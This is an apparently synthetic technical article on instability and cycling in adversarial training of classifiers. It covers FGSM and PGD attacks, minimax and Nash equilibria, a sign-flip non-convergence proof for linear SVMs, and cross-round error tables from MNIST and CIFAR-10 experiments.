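# Cycling and instability when a defender trains against a specific or learned attacker

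## The game between a defender and an attacker in training

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model robust by training it on inputs that make it fail. This model is the defender. It is an image classifier in most of the research, but it can also be a game-playing policy or a language model. The attacker produces these inputs and may be a short formula or a second trained model. Usually, the attacker finds inputs on which the current defender fails, the defender learns to handle them, and the attacker searches again.

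Sometimes the defender gets steadily harder to fool, as intended. But a defender that learns only to beat the latest attack may lose its resistance to an earlier one, and the two sides can then cycle through the same attacks and defenses. The defender may also make one particular attack fail while staying just as vulnerable to others.

### Finding the inputs that fool a model

The research on neural networks began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered correctly classified images almost imperceptibly, and the network misclassified them. They named such inputs adversarial examples and made one from every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

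The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Without this limit, the attacker could fool a classifier by replacing the whole picture. For images, a common rule is that no pixel may change by more than ε, or $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where δ is the perturbation added to the input x.

Within that budget the attacker wants to make the defender's loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible, where θ stands for the defender's parameters and y for the correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a cheap way to do this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

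$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The formula moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction, which would be the best attack if the loss were linear in the pixels. When an image has many pixels, these small changes add up to a large change in the loss. The method finds the exact worst case for logistic regression. For a neural network it extrapolates from a single point, but this is often good enough. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network that Goodfellow and his co-authors tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

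Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel outside the budget back within it. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on MNIST for 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, from a random starting point inside the budget. They also restarted it 100,000 times on single images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers, so they conjectured that PGD does about as well as any attack that uses only gradients. They conceded that isolated inputs with much higher loss might still exist.

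### One loss, two players

Adversarial training feeds these inputs back to the model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even blend of clean and attacked data:

$$\tfrac12 L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12 L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big).$$

The second term changes with θ because FGSM runs again on each new version of the model. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

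Mądry and colleagues wrote down the goal behind such recipes as one problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice they ran PGD on each batch of images and then took one gradient step on θ using the altered batch.

Both sides act on the same number in opposite directions, so this is a zero-sum game: whatever one player gains, the other loses. Write $f(u,v)$ for the loss when the defender plays strategy u (a setting of its parameters, say) and the attacker plays strategy v (a rule that assigns a perturbation to each input). A best response is the strategy that does best against one given strategy of the opponent. The attacker's is $v^*(u) = \arg\max_v f(u,v)$ and the defender's is $u^*(v) = \arg\min_u f(u,v)$. A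 Nash equilibrium, after Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, is a pair $(\bar u,\bar v)$ from which neither player gains by changing alone:

$$f(\bar u, v) \;\le\; f(\bar u,\bar v) \;\le\; f(u,\bar v) \quad \text{for all } u, v.$$

The minimax defence is the u with the smallest worst-case loss, $\max_v f(u,v)$. A mixed strategy is a random choice among strategies, each with a fixed probability.

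Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, describe adversarial training as alternating best response. In round $t$, the attacker plays $v_t = \arg\max_v f(u_{t-1}, v)$, then the defender plays $u_t = \arg\min_u f(u, v_t)$. In practice, training approximates the attacker's step with PGD and the defender's with stochastic gradient descent. They prove that a linear classifier may never converge even when both steps are exact.

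### Two features and no resting place

A much smaller game already shows why. Suppose a classifier has to tell two classes apart and every input carries two features, A and B. On clean data each feature predicts the class perfectly. The classifier may rely on A or on B. The attacker may corrupt one of them, so that it points to the wrong class. The error rates are:

| | Attacker corrupts A | Attacker corrupts B |
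|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on A | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier relies on B | 0 | 1 |

If the classifier starts with A, the attacker's best response is to corrupt A, which makes the error 1. Retraining on the corrupted data moves the classifier to B, which is intact, and the error drops to 0. The attacker then corrupts B, and the error returns to 1. Retraining moves the classifier back to A, and the error drops to 0 again. The attacker's best response is now to corrupt A, an attack the classifier had already beaten, and the cycle repeats. Someone who measured the error only after each retraining would always find it to be 0.

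Now let the classifier toss a coin for each input, relying on A with probability p and on B otherwise, while the attacker corrupts A with probability q. The expected error is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

At p = 1/2 the error is 1/2 for every q. At any other p the attacker can corrupt the feature the classifier favours and raise the error to the larger of p and 1 − p, which is above 1/2. The even mixture is therefore the minimax defence among mixed strategies, and it forms a Nash equilibrium with an attacker that also plays 50/50. Without mixing there is no equilibrium, since in each of the four cells one player would rather switch. The guarantee depends on the attacker not knowing which feature the classifier has drawn for a given input, because an attacker that knew would corrupt that feature every time.

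Over a full cycle of best responses, the classifier spends half its rounds on A and half on B. Its average play is therefore an even mixture of the two, which it does not use in any single round. This is the idea behind fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of its opponent's past play.

An error of 1/2 is poor, since a classifier that always gives the same answer does as well when the two classes are equally common. The example illustrates the movement between strategies, and the gap between a worst-case error of 1 for either pure strategy and 1/2 for the mixture. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a less symmetrical example, in which two classifiers each err on a quarter of clean inputs and on every input under attack. Choosing between them by coin flip keeps the clean error at a quarter and lowers the error under attack to three quarters.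 If the attacker responds with a predictable rule, the defender can do better by always using the classifier that the rule misses. If the attacker also randomises, the defender can no longer do this, and neither side can improve its result.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) contains a proof that its game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and that some randomised classifier beats any deterministic one in the worst case. Balcan and colleagues point out that this result assumes the attacker leaves an input alone when the perturbation would not change the prediction. In standard adversarial training, the attacker perturbs the input anyway. Under that rule, their linear game does have a pure equilibrium, but alternating best responses can fail to reach it, so cycling does not prove that no stable defence exists.

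### Anticipating the reply

A defender that trains against the latest attack minimises $f(u, v_t)$ with $v_t$ frozen. If that attack is "corrupt A", relying on B looks perfect. A minimax defender instead minimises $f(u, v^*(u))$, where $v^*(u)$ is the attacker's best response to the defence $u$. Relying on B then scores 1, because the attacker responds by corrupting B.

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, put this as a leader-follower game. The defender commits first and the attacker responds with full knowledge of the defence, a sensible order when a classifier's parameters are public. The order matters because it is always true that

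$$\max_v \min_u f(u,v) \;\le\; \min_u \max_v f(u,v).$$

Moving second is never a disadvantage. In the two-feature game, if neither player randomizes, the left side, where the defender moves second, is 0, and the right side, where the attacker moves second, is 1. A defender scored just after its own move gets the more favorable left-hand value, but it will face the right-hand value once the attacker responds. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides are equal when there are finitely many strategies and the players can randomize. In this game, both sides are then 1/2.

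The difference also appears in the gradient that trains the defender. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{df}{du} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial v^*}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}.$$

The first term is the change in loss if the attack stays fixed, and the second is the further change caused by the attack's response. Training against a fixed attack keeps only the first term. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that gradient descent cannot account for the response when the attack is FGSM, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. Hamm and Mehra derived the missing term for an attack that takes one plain gradient step. Including it amounts to adding a penalty on the squared norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input, which favors classifiers whose loss changes little under small input changes.

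PGD training freezes the attack too, yet it can work. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. If the frozen attack is the worst one for the current defender, a small enough step against it also lowers the worst-case loss. In the two-feature game, a defender that starts at p = 1 first faces the attack that corrupts A. Small steps lower p until it passes 1/2, when the worst attack becomes corrupting B and the next step pushes p back up. The defender then stays within one step of the minimax mixture, whereas full retraining would have moved it straight from p = 1 to p = 0.

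The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and his co-authors instead rely on their experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. The argument also fails if the defender takes a large step in response to one attack, or if the attack is not close to the worst one.

### What the defender trains against

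"Trained against FGSM" can describe quite different opponents, and each leaves the defender a different shortcut.

The simplest attacker is a stored set of adversarial examples, made once against an earlier model. The defender can fit those particular inputs and change little else. Hamm and Mehra ran FGSM on an undefended MNIST classifier (budget 0.3, on pixels scaled from −1 to 1) and got an error of 98.3%. After they retrained the classifier on such examples, its error was 1.5% on test images altered to fool the original version. When they ran FGSM again on the retrained classifier, the error was 89.2%. Szegedy and colleagues had used an intermediate approach, in which they kept a pool of examples and repeatedly replaced a random part of it with new ones.

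A fixed attack procedure stays the same but is run again on each new defender. Memorising examples no longer helps, since they change whenever the defender does, but the defender can still exploit the procedure's weaknesses. FGSM uses the gradient at a single point, so a defender can resist it if its gradient there stops pointing to the harmful inputs, which researchers call gradient masking. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. With a small budget, the loss is often close to linear over the inputs the attacker can reach. FGSM and PGD then find nearly the same inputs, so a defender can rarely resist FGSM without also resisting PGD.

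A learned attacker has its own parameters. Hamm and Mehra's attack network takes an image and its label, passes them through three fully connected layers, and returns an altered image within the budget. Training updates its parameters $v$ by gradient ascent on the defender's loss $f$: $v \leftarrow v + \sigma\,\partial f/\partial v$, where σ is the step size. Unlike a fixed procedure, this attacker starts each round with the parameters it learned in the last one and needs time to adapt, so a defender can gain by changing faster than the attacker learns. The defender can also gain because the network produces only perturbations that its architecture allows and that it has learned to make.

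### Four things people call instability

Cycling means that the players return to earlier strategies, so attacks that the defender had already beaten work again. The swings stay the same size, as they do in the two-feature game.

In a growing oscillation, each swing is wider than the last, and the players move away from the equilibrium they circle. Update steps that are too large or badly timed often cause this, and a different update rule may converge in the same game.

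Training can also settle on a bad solution without oscillating, and the loss curve looks healthy or at least flat. The networks that overfitted to FGSM are one example. Mądry and colleagues report another, in which very small networks trained against PGD learned to give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could have made them accurate.

In mode collapse, a learned attacker's output shrinks to a few kinds of attack, even though other kinds would work just as well. The defender then trains only on those few. This can start a cycle if the attacker switches to a neglected kind each time the defender learns to resist the current ones.

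Training against stored past attacks can help a defender that keeps becoming vulnerable again to attacks it had learned to resist. It does little for a defender that has learned to make FGSM ineffective, because every stored attack is also FGSM.

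## Why a linear classifier keeps reversing its weights

In the two-feature game, the classifier used only one feature. A linear classifier can give weight to all its features at once, and the attacker can shift all of them a little. The non-convergence proof by Balcan and colleagues covers this setting and identifies the step that keeps the classifier's weights changing.

### A game with an exact attack

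Each input x is a list of numbers, its features, and belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total, $w^\top x$. The defender chooses the weights w. The attacker adds a perturbation δ(x, y) that changes no feature by more than ε. Both act on the loss of a soft-margin support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier:

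$$U(\delta,w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta(x,y)))\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero for any input whose score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The second term penalises large weights, with strength λ. The defender minimises U and the attacker maximises it.

The analysis assumes that each feature averages $\mu_i$ in class +1 and $-\mu_i$ in class −1, and that the features are independent given the class. A feature is non-robust when $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then push its average to zero or to the other class's side. All other features are robust.

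The distinction goes back to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which used it to explain why robust classifiers often lose accuracy on clean data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) extended it to any function f of the input. There, f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after the attacker makes y·f(x) as small as the budget allows. For a single number $x_i$ with a positive mean, the attack lowers the average from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_i-\varepsilon$, so the two definitions agree. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based on means misses some features. Two classes can have the same mean on a feature but distributions so different in shape that no small shift makes them alike.

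For a linear classifier, the attacker does not need a search procedure such as PGD. It wants $y\,w^\top\delta$ to be as low as possible. Each term $y\,w_i\delta_i$ reaches its lowest value, $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, at $\delta_i=-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, so the best attack is

$$\delta(x,y)=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

This depends on the class and the signs of the weights, but not on x or the weights' magnitudes. The attack therefore shifts each class as a whole towards the other side without changing its shape.

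### The sign flip

The central result (Theorem 1) is that a positive weight on a non-robust feature becomes zero or negative after the next round, and a negative weight becomes zero or positive.

To prove it, suppose that feature i has a positive weight. The attack shifts it by −yε, so its mean in class +1 becomes $m=\mu_i-\varepsilon$, which is at most zero because the feature is non-robust. The defender now retrains on the shifted data. Suppose the new weight, $v_i$, were positive again. Write r for the part of $y\,v^\top x$ that comes from all the other features, and $x_i$ for the shifted feature. The hinge loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average:

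$$\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\max(0,\,1-r-v_i\,y\,x_i)\;\ge\;\max(0,\,1-r-v_i m)\;\ge\;\max(0,\,1-r).$$

Independence lets us average over $x_i$ while r stays fixed, and the last step holds because $-v_i m \ge 0$. The right-hand side is the loss with $v_i$ set to zero, so dropping the feature would not raise the hinge loss and would lower the penalty by $\lambda v_i^2/2$. A positive $v_i$ therefore cannot be the best response. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a negative weight, since the attack then raises the mean to $\mu_i+\varepsilon$, which is at least zero.

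Take one feature with mean 0.01 and a budget of 0.02. While the weight is small enough for the hinge loss to stay above zero, the defender's loss on a feature with attacked mean m is $1-wm+\lambda w^2/2$, and its minimum is at w = m/λ. With λ = 0.01, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Weight before the attack | Attacked mean | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 | −1 |
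| 2 | −1 | 0.01 + 0.02 = +0.03 | +3 |
| 3 | +3 | 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 | −1 |

The swings are unequal because the attack opposes the feature's natural signal in one round and adds to it in the next. When the weight is negative, the attacker does the most damage by pushing the feature further in its natural direction, and the retrained classifier then gives the feature more weight than clean data would justify. A defender that trained against the average of all past attacks would not swing back and forth like this.

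### Why the whole classifier fails to settle

The flips matter mainly when the classifier puts more than a small share of its weight on non-robust features, and Theorem 2 describes data on which it does. Balcan and colleagues adapt this data from Tsipras and colleagues. One strong feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise, and d weak features each have a small mean $\mu_j$ below ε. Tsipras and colleagues gave the weak features bell-shaped distributions, but Balcan and colleagues allow any distribution with that mean and a bounded variance.

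A classifier still relies on weak features right after an attacker has tampered with them because the strong feature is wrong on a fraction 1 − p of the inputs. The attack has moved every weak feature by a known amount in a consistent direction, so combining many of them can still separate the classes almost without error, once the weights have the signs that suit the shifted data.

The proof compares these two costs and needs three things: a strong feature that is not too reliable, enough weak signal in total, and a λ that is large relative to the variance of the features. The simplified version also requires $\varepsilon>2\mu_j$, so that a weak feature with mean $\mu_j$ is at least as far from zero after the attack as before. When all this holds, the weak features carry at least this share of the squared weight in every round:

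$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\sum_j(\mu_j+\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Theorem 3 combines these results to show that the classifier cannot converge. A weight that goes from positive to zero or below has moved by at least its original size, so the whole weight vector moves in each round by at least the combined size of the weak weights. The share above and a lower bound on the length of w keep that combined size away from zero.

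The theorem only rules out convergence, but exact cycling also follows. The attack depends only on the signs of the weights, and there are finitely many sign patterns. For each pattern the defender has one best response, because the penalty makes its loss strictly convex. A pattern must therefore eventually recur, and from then on the same attacks and classifiers repeat in the same order. The weights also stay bounded. Setting them all to zero gives a loss of 1, so every best response has a loss of at most 1, which limits the length of w to at most $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$.

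### The attack that leaves nothing to learn

Although training does not settle, the game has an equilibrium. In the one that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker uses its full budget on the robust features but shifts each non-robust feature by $-y\mu_j$, so that the feature averages zero in both classes. In the one-feature example, the attacker uses only half its budget, moving the mean by 0.01.

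If the attacker used the full budget, the feature would have a mean of −0.01, and the defender could use this signal by making the weight negative. A mean of zero provides no signal. The argument behind the sign flip now rules out both positive and negative weights, so the best weight is zero. At that weight, no change to the feature can affect the score, so the attacker loses nothing by using less than the full budget, and neither side can gain by changing its choice.

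There can be several equilibrium attacks, but they all go with the same classifier. Suppose $(\delta_u,u)$ and $(\delta_v,v)$ are both equilibria. Each player's choice is a best response to the other's, which gives

$$U(\delta_v,u)\le U(\delta_u,u)\le U(\delta_u,v)\le U(\delta_v,v)\le U(\delta_v,u).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. In particular, u and v do equally well against $\delta_u$. Since the defender has only one best response to any attack, u = v. The constructed equilibrium gives non-robust features zero weight, so every equilibrium does too.

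Alternating best responses would move away from this classifier even if they started there. When a feature's weight is zero, all shifts of that feature are equally good for the attacker, but only one gives the defender no reason to change the weight. Because sign(0) = 0, the attack formula instead leaves the feature unshifted, and the defender then trains on its clean mean of 0.01. In the example, the weight starts to cycle, going from 0 to +1, then to −1, then to +3.

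### Putting the attack into the loss

Balcan and colleagues compare this procedure with what they call optimal adversarial training, which inserts the attack formula into the loss before minimising it:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i|)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2.$$

The attack now changes as the weights change. A weight $w_i$ on a non-robust feature improves the average score by at most $|\mu_i||w_i|$, but the attack reduces the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, which is at least as much, so the best weight is exactly zero. Theorem 7 establishes this for every game of this kind, and Tsipras and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for normally distributed features. The resulting classifier is the minimax defence, which is also the equilibrium classifier.

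In the one-feature example, alternating training keeps overshooting the weight that minimizes the worst-case loss. Apart from the small penalty, that loss is V-shaped with its minimum at w = 0, rising by 0.01 per unit of weight to the right and 0.03 per unit to the left. When the defender's weight is positive, freezing the attack extends the right arm of the V in a straight line through zero. The frozen loss keeps falling to the left of zero, so full retraining moves the weight to −1. Freezing the attacker's response there extends the left arm in the same way, and the next retraining moves the weight to +3. The classifier's loss against the attack it has just trained on is 0.995 at −1 and 0.955 at +3, both lower than the loss of 1 at zero, but the attacker's next response raises these losses to 1.035 and 1.075.

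### What the two methods did in practice

In their first experiment, Balcan and colleagues generated data with 2,000 dimensions. The strong feature matched the label with probability 0.7, the weak features had a mean and standard deviation of 0.01, and the attacker's budget was 0.02. They could measure robustness exactly because a simple formula gives the distance from a point to a linear classifier's boundary. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under attack, and its weights kept fluctuating. Optimal adversarial training reached about 70% accuracy on both.

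That 70% is the best possible robust accuracy on this data. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the attacker's budget is at least twice the weak features' mean, a classifier with clean error e has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$. The attacker can make one class's weak features indistinguishable from the other's, so only the strong feature is still reliable. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy, $1-e$, and the two limits meet at p, which is 0.7 here.

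The alternating method's perfect clean accuracy can be explained by an imbalance in its weights. If all the weak weights had flipped together, the classifier would have failed on nearly every clean input in every second round. But after 50 steps, the positive weights were larger in magnitude than the negative ones. The one-feature cycle has the same imbalance. If half the features had a weight of +3 and half had −1, the positive weights would outweigh the negative ones on clean data, but the attacker could still overturn every prediction.

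The second experiment used real images, the handwritten zeros and ones in MNIST. With a budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps per round, robust accuracy at step 10 was about 20% for alternating training and about 80% for the optimal version. The weights changed by around 0.3 per step in alternating training, almost three times as much as in the optimal version. At 96/255, robust accuracy was 0% for alternating training and around 50% for the optimal version. At 128/255, both were 0%; an attacker with that budget can turn every pixel mid-grey, which erases the digit.

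The most informative experiment varied the number of gradient steps the defender takes on each frozen attack. With one step per round, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. With two steps, alternating training lost 10%, and with three it lost almost 20%. The optimal version improved slightly as the steps increased. More steps bring the defender closer to an exact best response, so alternating training got worse as it came closer to the procedure in the proof.

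Balcan and colleagues call it surprising that alternating training matches optimal adversarial training at one step, but Charles, Wright and colleagues had already given the reason, Danskin's theorem, in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019). In a linear classifier, both methods add ε·sign(w) to the gradient of every input that still has a positive hinge loss, so their first step is the same. They differ from the second step onwards, when optimal adversarial training uses the current signs of w and alternating training still uses the old ones.

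The worst-case loss of a linear SVM is convex, so a defender that takes one small step after each attacker response, and shrinks the step size over time, converges to the minimum, which is the equilibrium classifier. The attacker plays its exact best response throughout, so the weights keep reversing because the defender moves too far before the attacker responds again.

Charles and colleagues found a similar contrast on data that some linear classifier separates with a margin even under attack. With one gradient step per round, training reaches a robust classifier in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially as that margin shrinks. Retraining each round to an arbitrary classifier that fits all the data can take exponentially many rounds in the dimension, even if the training set keeps every past attack. Their example allows the worst choice among all classifiers that fit, whereas the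 SVM penalty selects one, so the example shows how slow full retraining can be but does not show a cycle. On the same kind of data, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove that with gradient steps the weights converge in direction to the classifier with the widest margin.

Training a neural network with PGD, as Mądry and colleagues did, resembles the one-step case more than the exact best-response case. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of exact best responses may not hold in practice and offer their analysis as a starting point. Their procedure is much closer to retraining a network to convergence on a stored set of attacked images and then attacking it again.

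The loss is no longer convex for neural networks, so small steps carry no general guarantee. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a guarantee for one kind of structured data, whose inputs contain both robust and non-robust features. On this data, standard training leads to solutions that depend on the non-robust features, while adversarial training leads to robust solutions.

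### How far the proof reaches

The synthetic experiment does not satisfy the conditions of the non-convergence theorem. The simplified theorem requires a budget of more than twice the mean, and the experiment's budget of 0.02 is exactly twice its mean of 0.01. This difference does not matter, because the attack leaves the weak features just as far from zero as before, and the full theorem does not have this requirement. But with the experiment's means and variances, the full theorem requires p to be below about 0.49 whatever the value of λ, and λ to be at least about 2. The experiment used p = 0.7 and λ = 0.01. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for non-convergence, and the sign flip does not depend on them. The experiment is therefore evidence that the instability extends beyond the cases the theorem covers, rather than a check of the theorem.

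The paper also misstates the role of dimension. Balcan and colleagues write that the length of the weak features' mean vector grows as O(d), which they take to mean that the conditions hold once d is large enough. If all d means equal μ, the length is μ√d, so it grows only with the square root of d. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 1 and p is 0.7. Even with the most favourable λ, the simplified theorem requires a length of about 8. With means of 0.01, that takes 640,000 weak features, whereas growth in proportion to d would suggest 800.

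In the original setting of Tsipras and colleagues, each mean shrinks like 1/√d as features are added, so the length of the mean vector does not grow. With means of 4/√d, the length stays at 4, and the simplified condition fails for every p of one half or more. The theorem remains correct, but it requires enough total signal, which adding ever weaker features may never provide.

How much of this applies to images depends on whether networks use non-robust features in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues have good evidence that networks can learn from them. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled the image with that class. The labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images was accurate on the normal test set, so it must have learned from the small alterations. In adversarial training, the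 attacked images contain similar alterations but keep their correct labels. A network trained for long on one frozen set of attacked images could learn to treat an alteration as evidence against the class it normally indicates, much as the linear classifier turns a weight negative. The experiment does not show that this would happen, because correctly labelled images also contain robust features that agree with the label.

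Some attacks do not work through such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes what it calls adversarial bugs, which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. A defender that learns to resist these inputs does not necessarily face a reversed signal afterward, and when there is no such signal, the sign-flip argument does not apply.

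In *AT-Field*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption of independent features. They argue that features in deep classifiers are related to one another, and that these classifiers also have no simple formula for the best attack. They instead look for the instability in how training examples affect one another. If two examples from different classes lie close together in the network's internal representation but fall into different batches, a step that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other, so they conclude that training can cycle between the two. They expect this to happen more often in adversarial training, because an attack moves an image towards another class.

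Their remedy is to find the clean image most similar to each attacked one and include it in the same update. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, this raised clean accuracy from 82.25% to 83.07% over the method they built on. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks, rose from 48.33% to 48.58%. These gains are too small to be strong evidence about the cause. The argument also has a gap, because all batches update the same network and gradient descent can still lower their total loss on average. Two batches that push the weights in opposite directions slow training, but ordinary training routinely copes with such conflicts by using small steps. Xu and colleagues show that neighbouring examples can conflict, but not that a deep network returns to its earlier states as the linear classifier does.

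## Retraining a neural network round after round, and how to tell cycling from progress

No formula gives a neural network's best response to an attack, but fully retraining the network in every round approximates that response. Hamm and Mehra did this for 80 rounds with a convolutional network on MNIST. In each round they ran FGSM on the current classifier, then retrained it on an equal mixture of clean images and the newly attacked ones, all correctly labeled. The mixture contained no attacked images from earlier rounds.

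They then tested classifiers from several rounds on attacks from several rounds. These are the error rates with a budget of 0.2, on pixels scaled from −1 to 1 (the same as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1):

| Classifier | Clean images | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 80 | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 2.6% | 93.3% | 21.5% | 8.9% | 93.3% |
| After round 1 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 81.6% | 6.7% | 81.6% |
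| After round 2 | 0.8% | 90.4% | 1.0% | 8.2% | 84.0% |
| After round 80 | 0.7% | 8.7% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 13.1% |

Attack 1 is FGSM run on the original classifier, attack 2 is FGSM run on the classifier from round 1, and so on. The fresh attack in each row is FGSM run on that row's classifier.

The first two rounds look like the two-feature game. Retraining on attack 1 makes it harmless but leaves the classifier open to attack 2. Retraining on attack 2 brings the error on attack 1 back to 90.4%, almost as high as before any retraining. As in that game, the error measured right after each retraining stays at around 1%, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

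By round 80 the picture depends on the budget:

| Budget | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 80 | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.2 | 8.7% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 13.1% |
| 0.3 | 35.2% | 11.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.4 | 68.8% | 33.0% | 2.9% | 3.1% |

At the two larger budgets, the classifier had become very good at resisting the current attack. With a budget of 0.3, the error on a fresh attack fell from 89.2% after round 1 to 4.3% after round 80. Yet attack 1 still fooled the classifier on more than a third of the images, and on more than two thirds at 0.4. (A later table in the same paper lists 35.2% and 68.8% as errors on the current attack, but these are the figures for attack 1.)

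The low errors on fresh attacks are therefore misleading. The images from attack 1 lie within the same budget, so the worst-case error at 0.4, which an exact best response would cause, is at least 68.8%. A fresh run of FGSM caused an error of only 3.1%. The error on fresh attacks also fell as the budget grew from 0.2 to 0.4, although a larger budget gives the attacker more options. At 0.3, attack 80 caused an error of only 8.7% on the original classifier, which had never trained on an attack, compared with 98.3% for attack 1. Attacks normally lose some strength on a network they were not made for, but gradient masking would also produce this pattern. Part of the apparent progress probably came from the attack getting worse.

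Hamm and Mehra also trained a classifier that took only one gradient step after each fresh FGSM attack. At 0.4, its highest error on any FGSM attack in the comparison was 35.5%, about half that of the classifier from round 80. Adding their penalty on the input gradient lowered that error to 22.1%. This fits the linear case, where small steps were safer than full retraining. At 0.2, however, the small-step classifier did slightly worse than the one from round 80 (15.7% against 13.1%).

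On CIFAR-10, the classifier stayed resistant to old attacks, but that did not help it against the next one. With a budget of 0.05, its error on attack 1 was 42.5% after round 1, 42.2% after round 2 and 37.0% after round 40. Its error on a fresh attack fell from 53.3% to 50.1% and then rose to 58.8%.

### Reading a cross-round table

The tables above are excerpts from what one can call a cross-round table, which tests every round's defender against every round's attacker. The rows are defenders and the columns are attacks, both in order of training. Each cell on the diagonal holds a defender's error on the attack it has just trained on. The cell to its right holds the same defender's error on the next attack, which the attacker made against it. An ordinary training log contains only these two sets of cells. Forgetting shows up in the cells left of the diagonal, where newer defenders are tested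 on older attacks.

In the two-feature game, the full table is a checkerboard:

| | Attack 1 (corrupts A) | Attack 2 (corrupts B) | Attack 3 (corrupts A) | Attack 4 (corrupts B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 (relies on B) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defender 2 (relies on A) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defender 3 (relies on B) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defender 4 (relies on A) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The columns for attacks 1 and 3 are the same, so the attacker has returned to an earlier strategy. Repeating columns and rows together indicate a cycle. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, both would repeat every three rounds.

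A network can also forget without cycling. The error then rises from the diagonal towards the left, but the new columns on the right do not resemble the old ones. For example, at a budget of 0.3, the MNIST classifier from round 80 has an error of 2.1% on attack 80, 11.7% on attack 2 and 35.2% on attack 1. The distinction matters because a network that forgets might have been able to resist all of these attacks at once if it had kept training on them, whereas no single pure strategy in the two-feature game can resist every attack.

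If the defender is making steady progress, errors are low everywhere to the left of the diagonal, and fresh attacks do less damage from round to round. Errors should also be high in the upper right of the table, where new attacks are tested on older classifiers, if the attacker is still strong. Attack 80 fails this check on MNIST, where it caused errors of less than 9% on all three older classifiers at a budget of 0.2.

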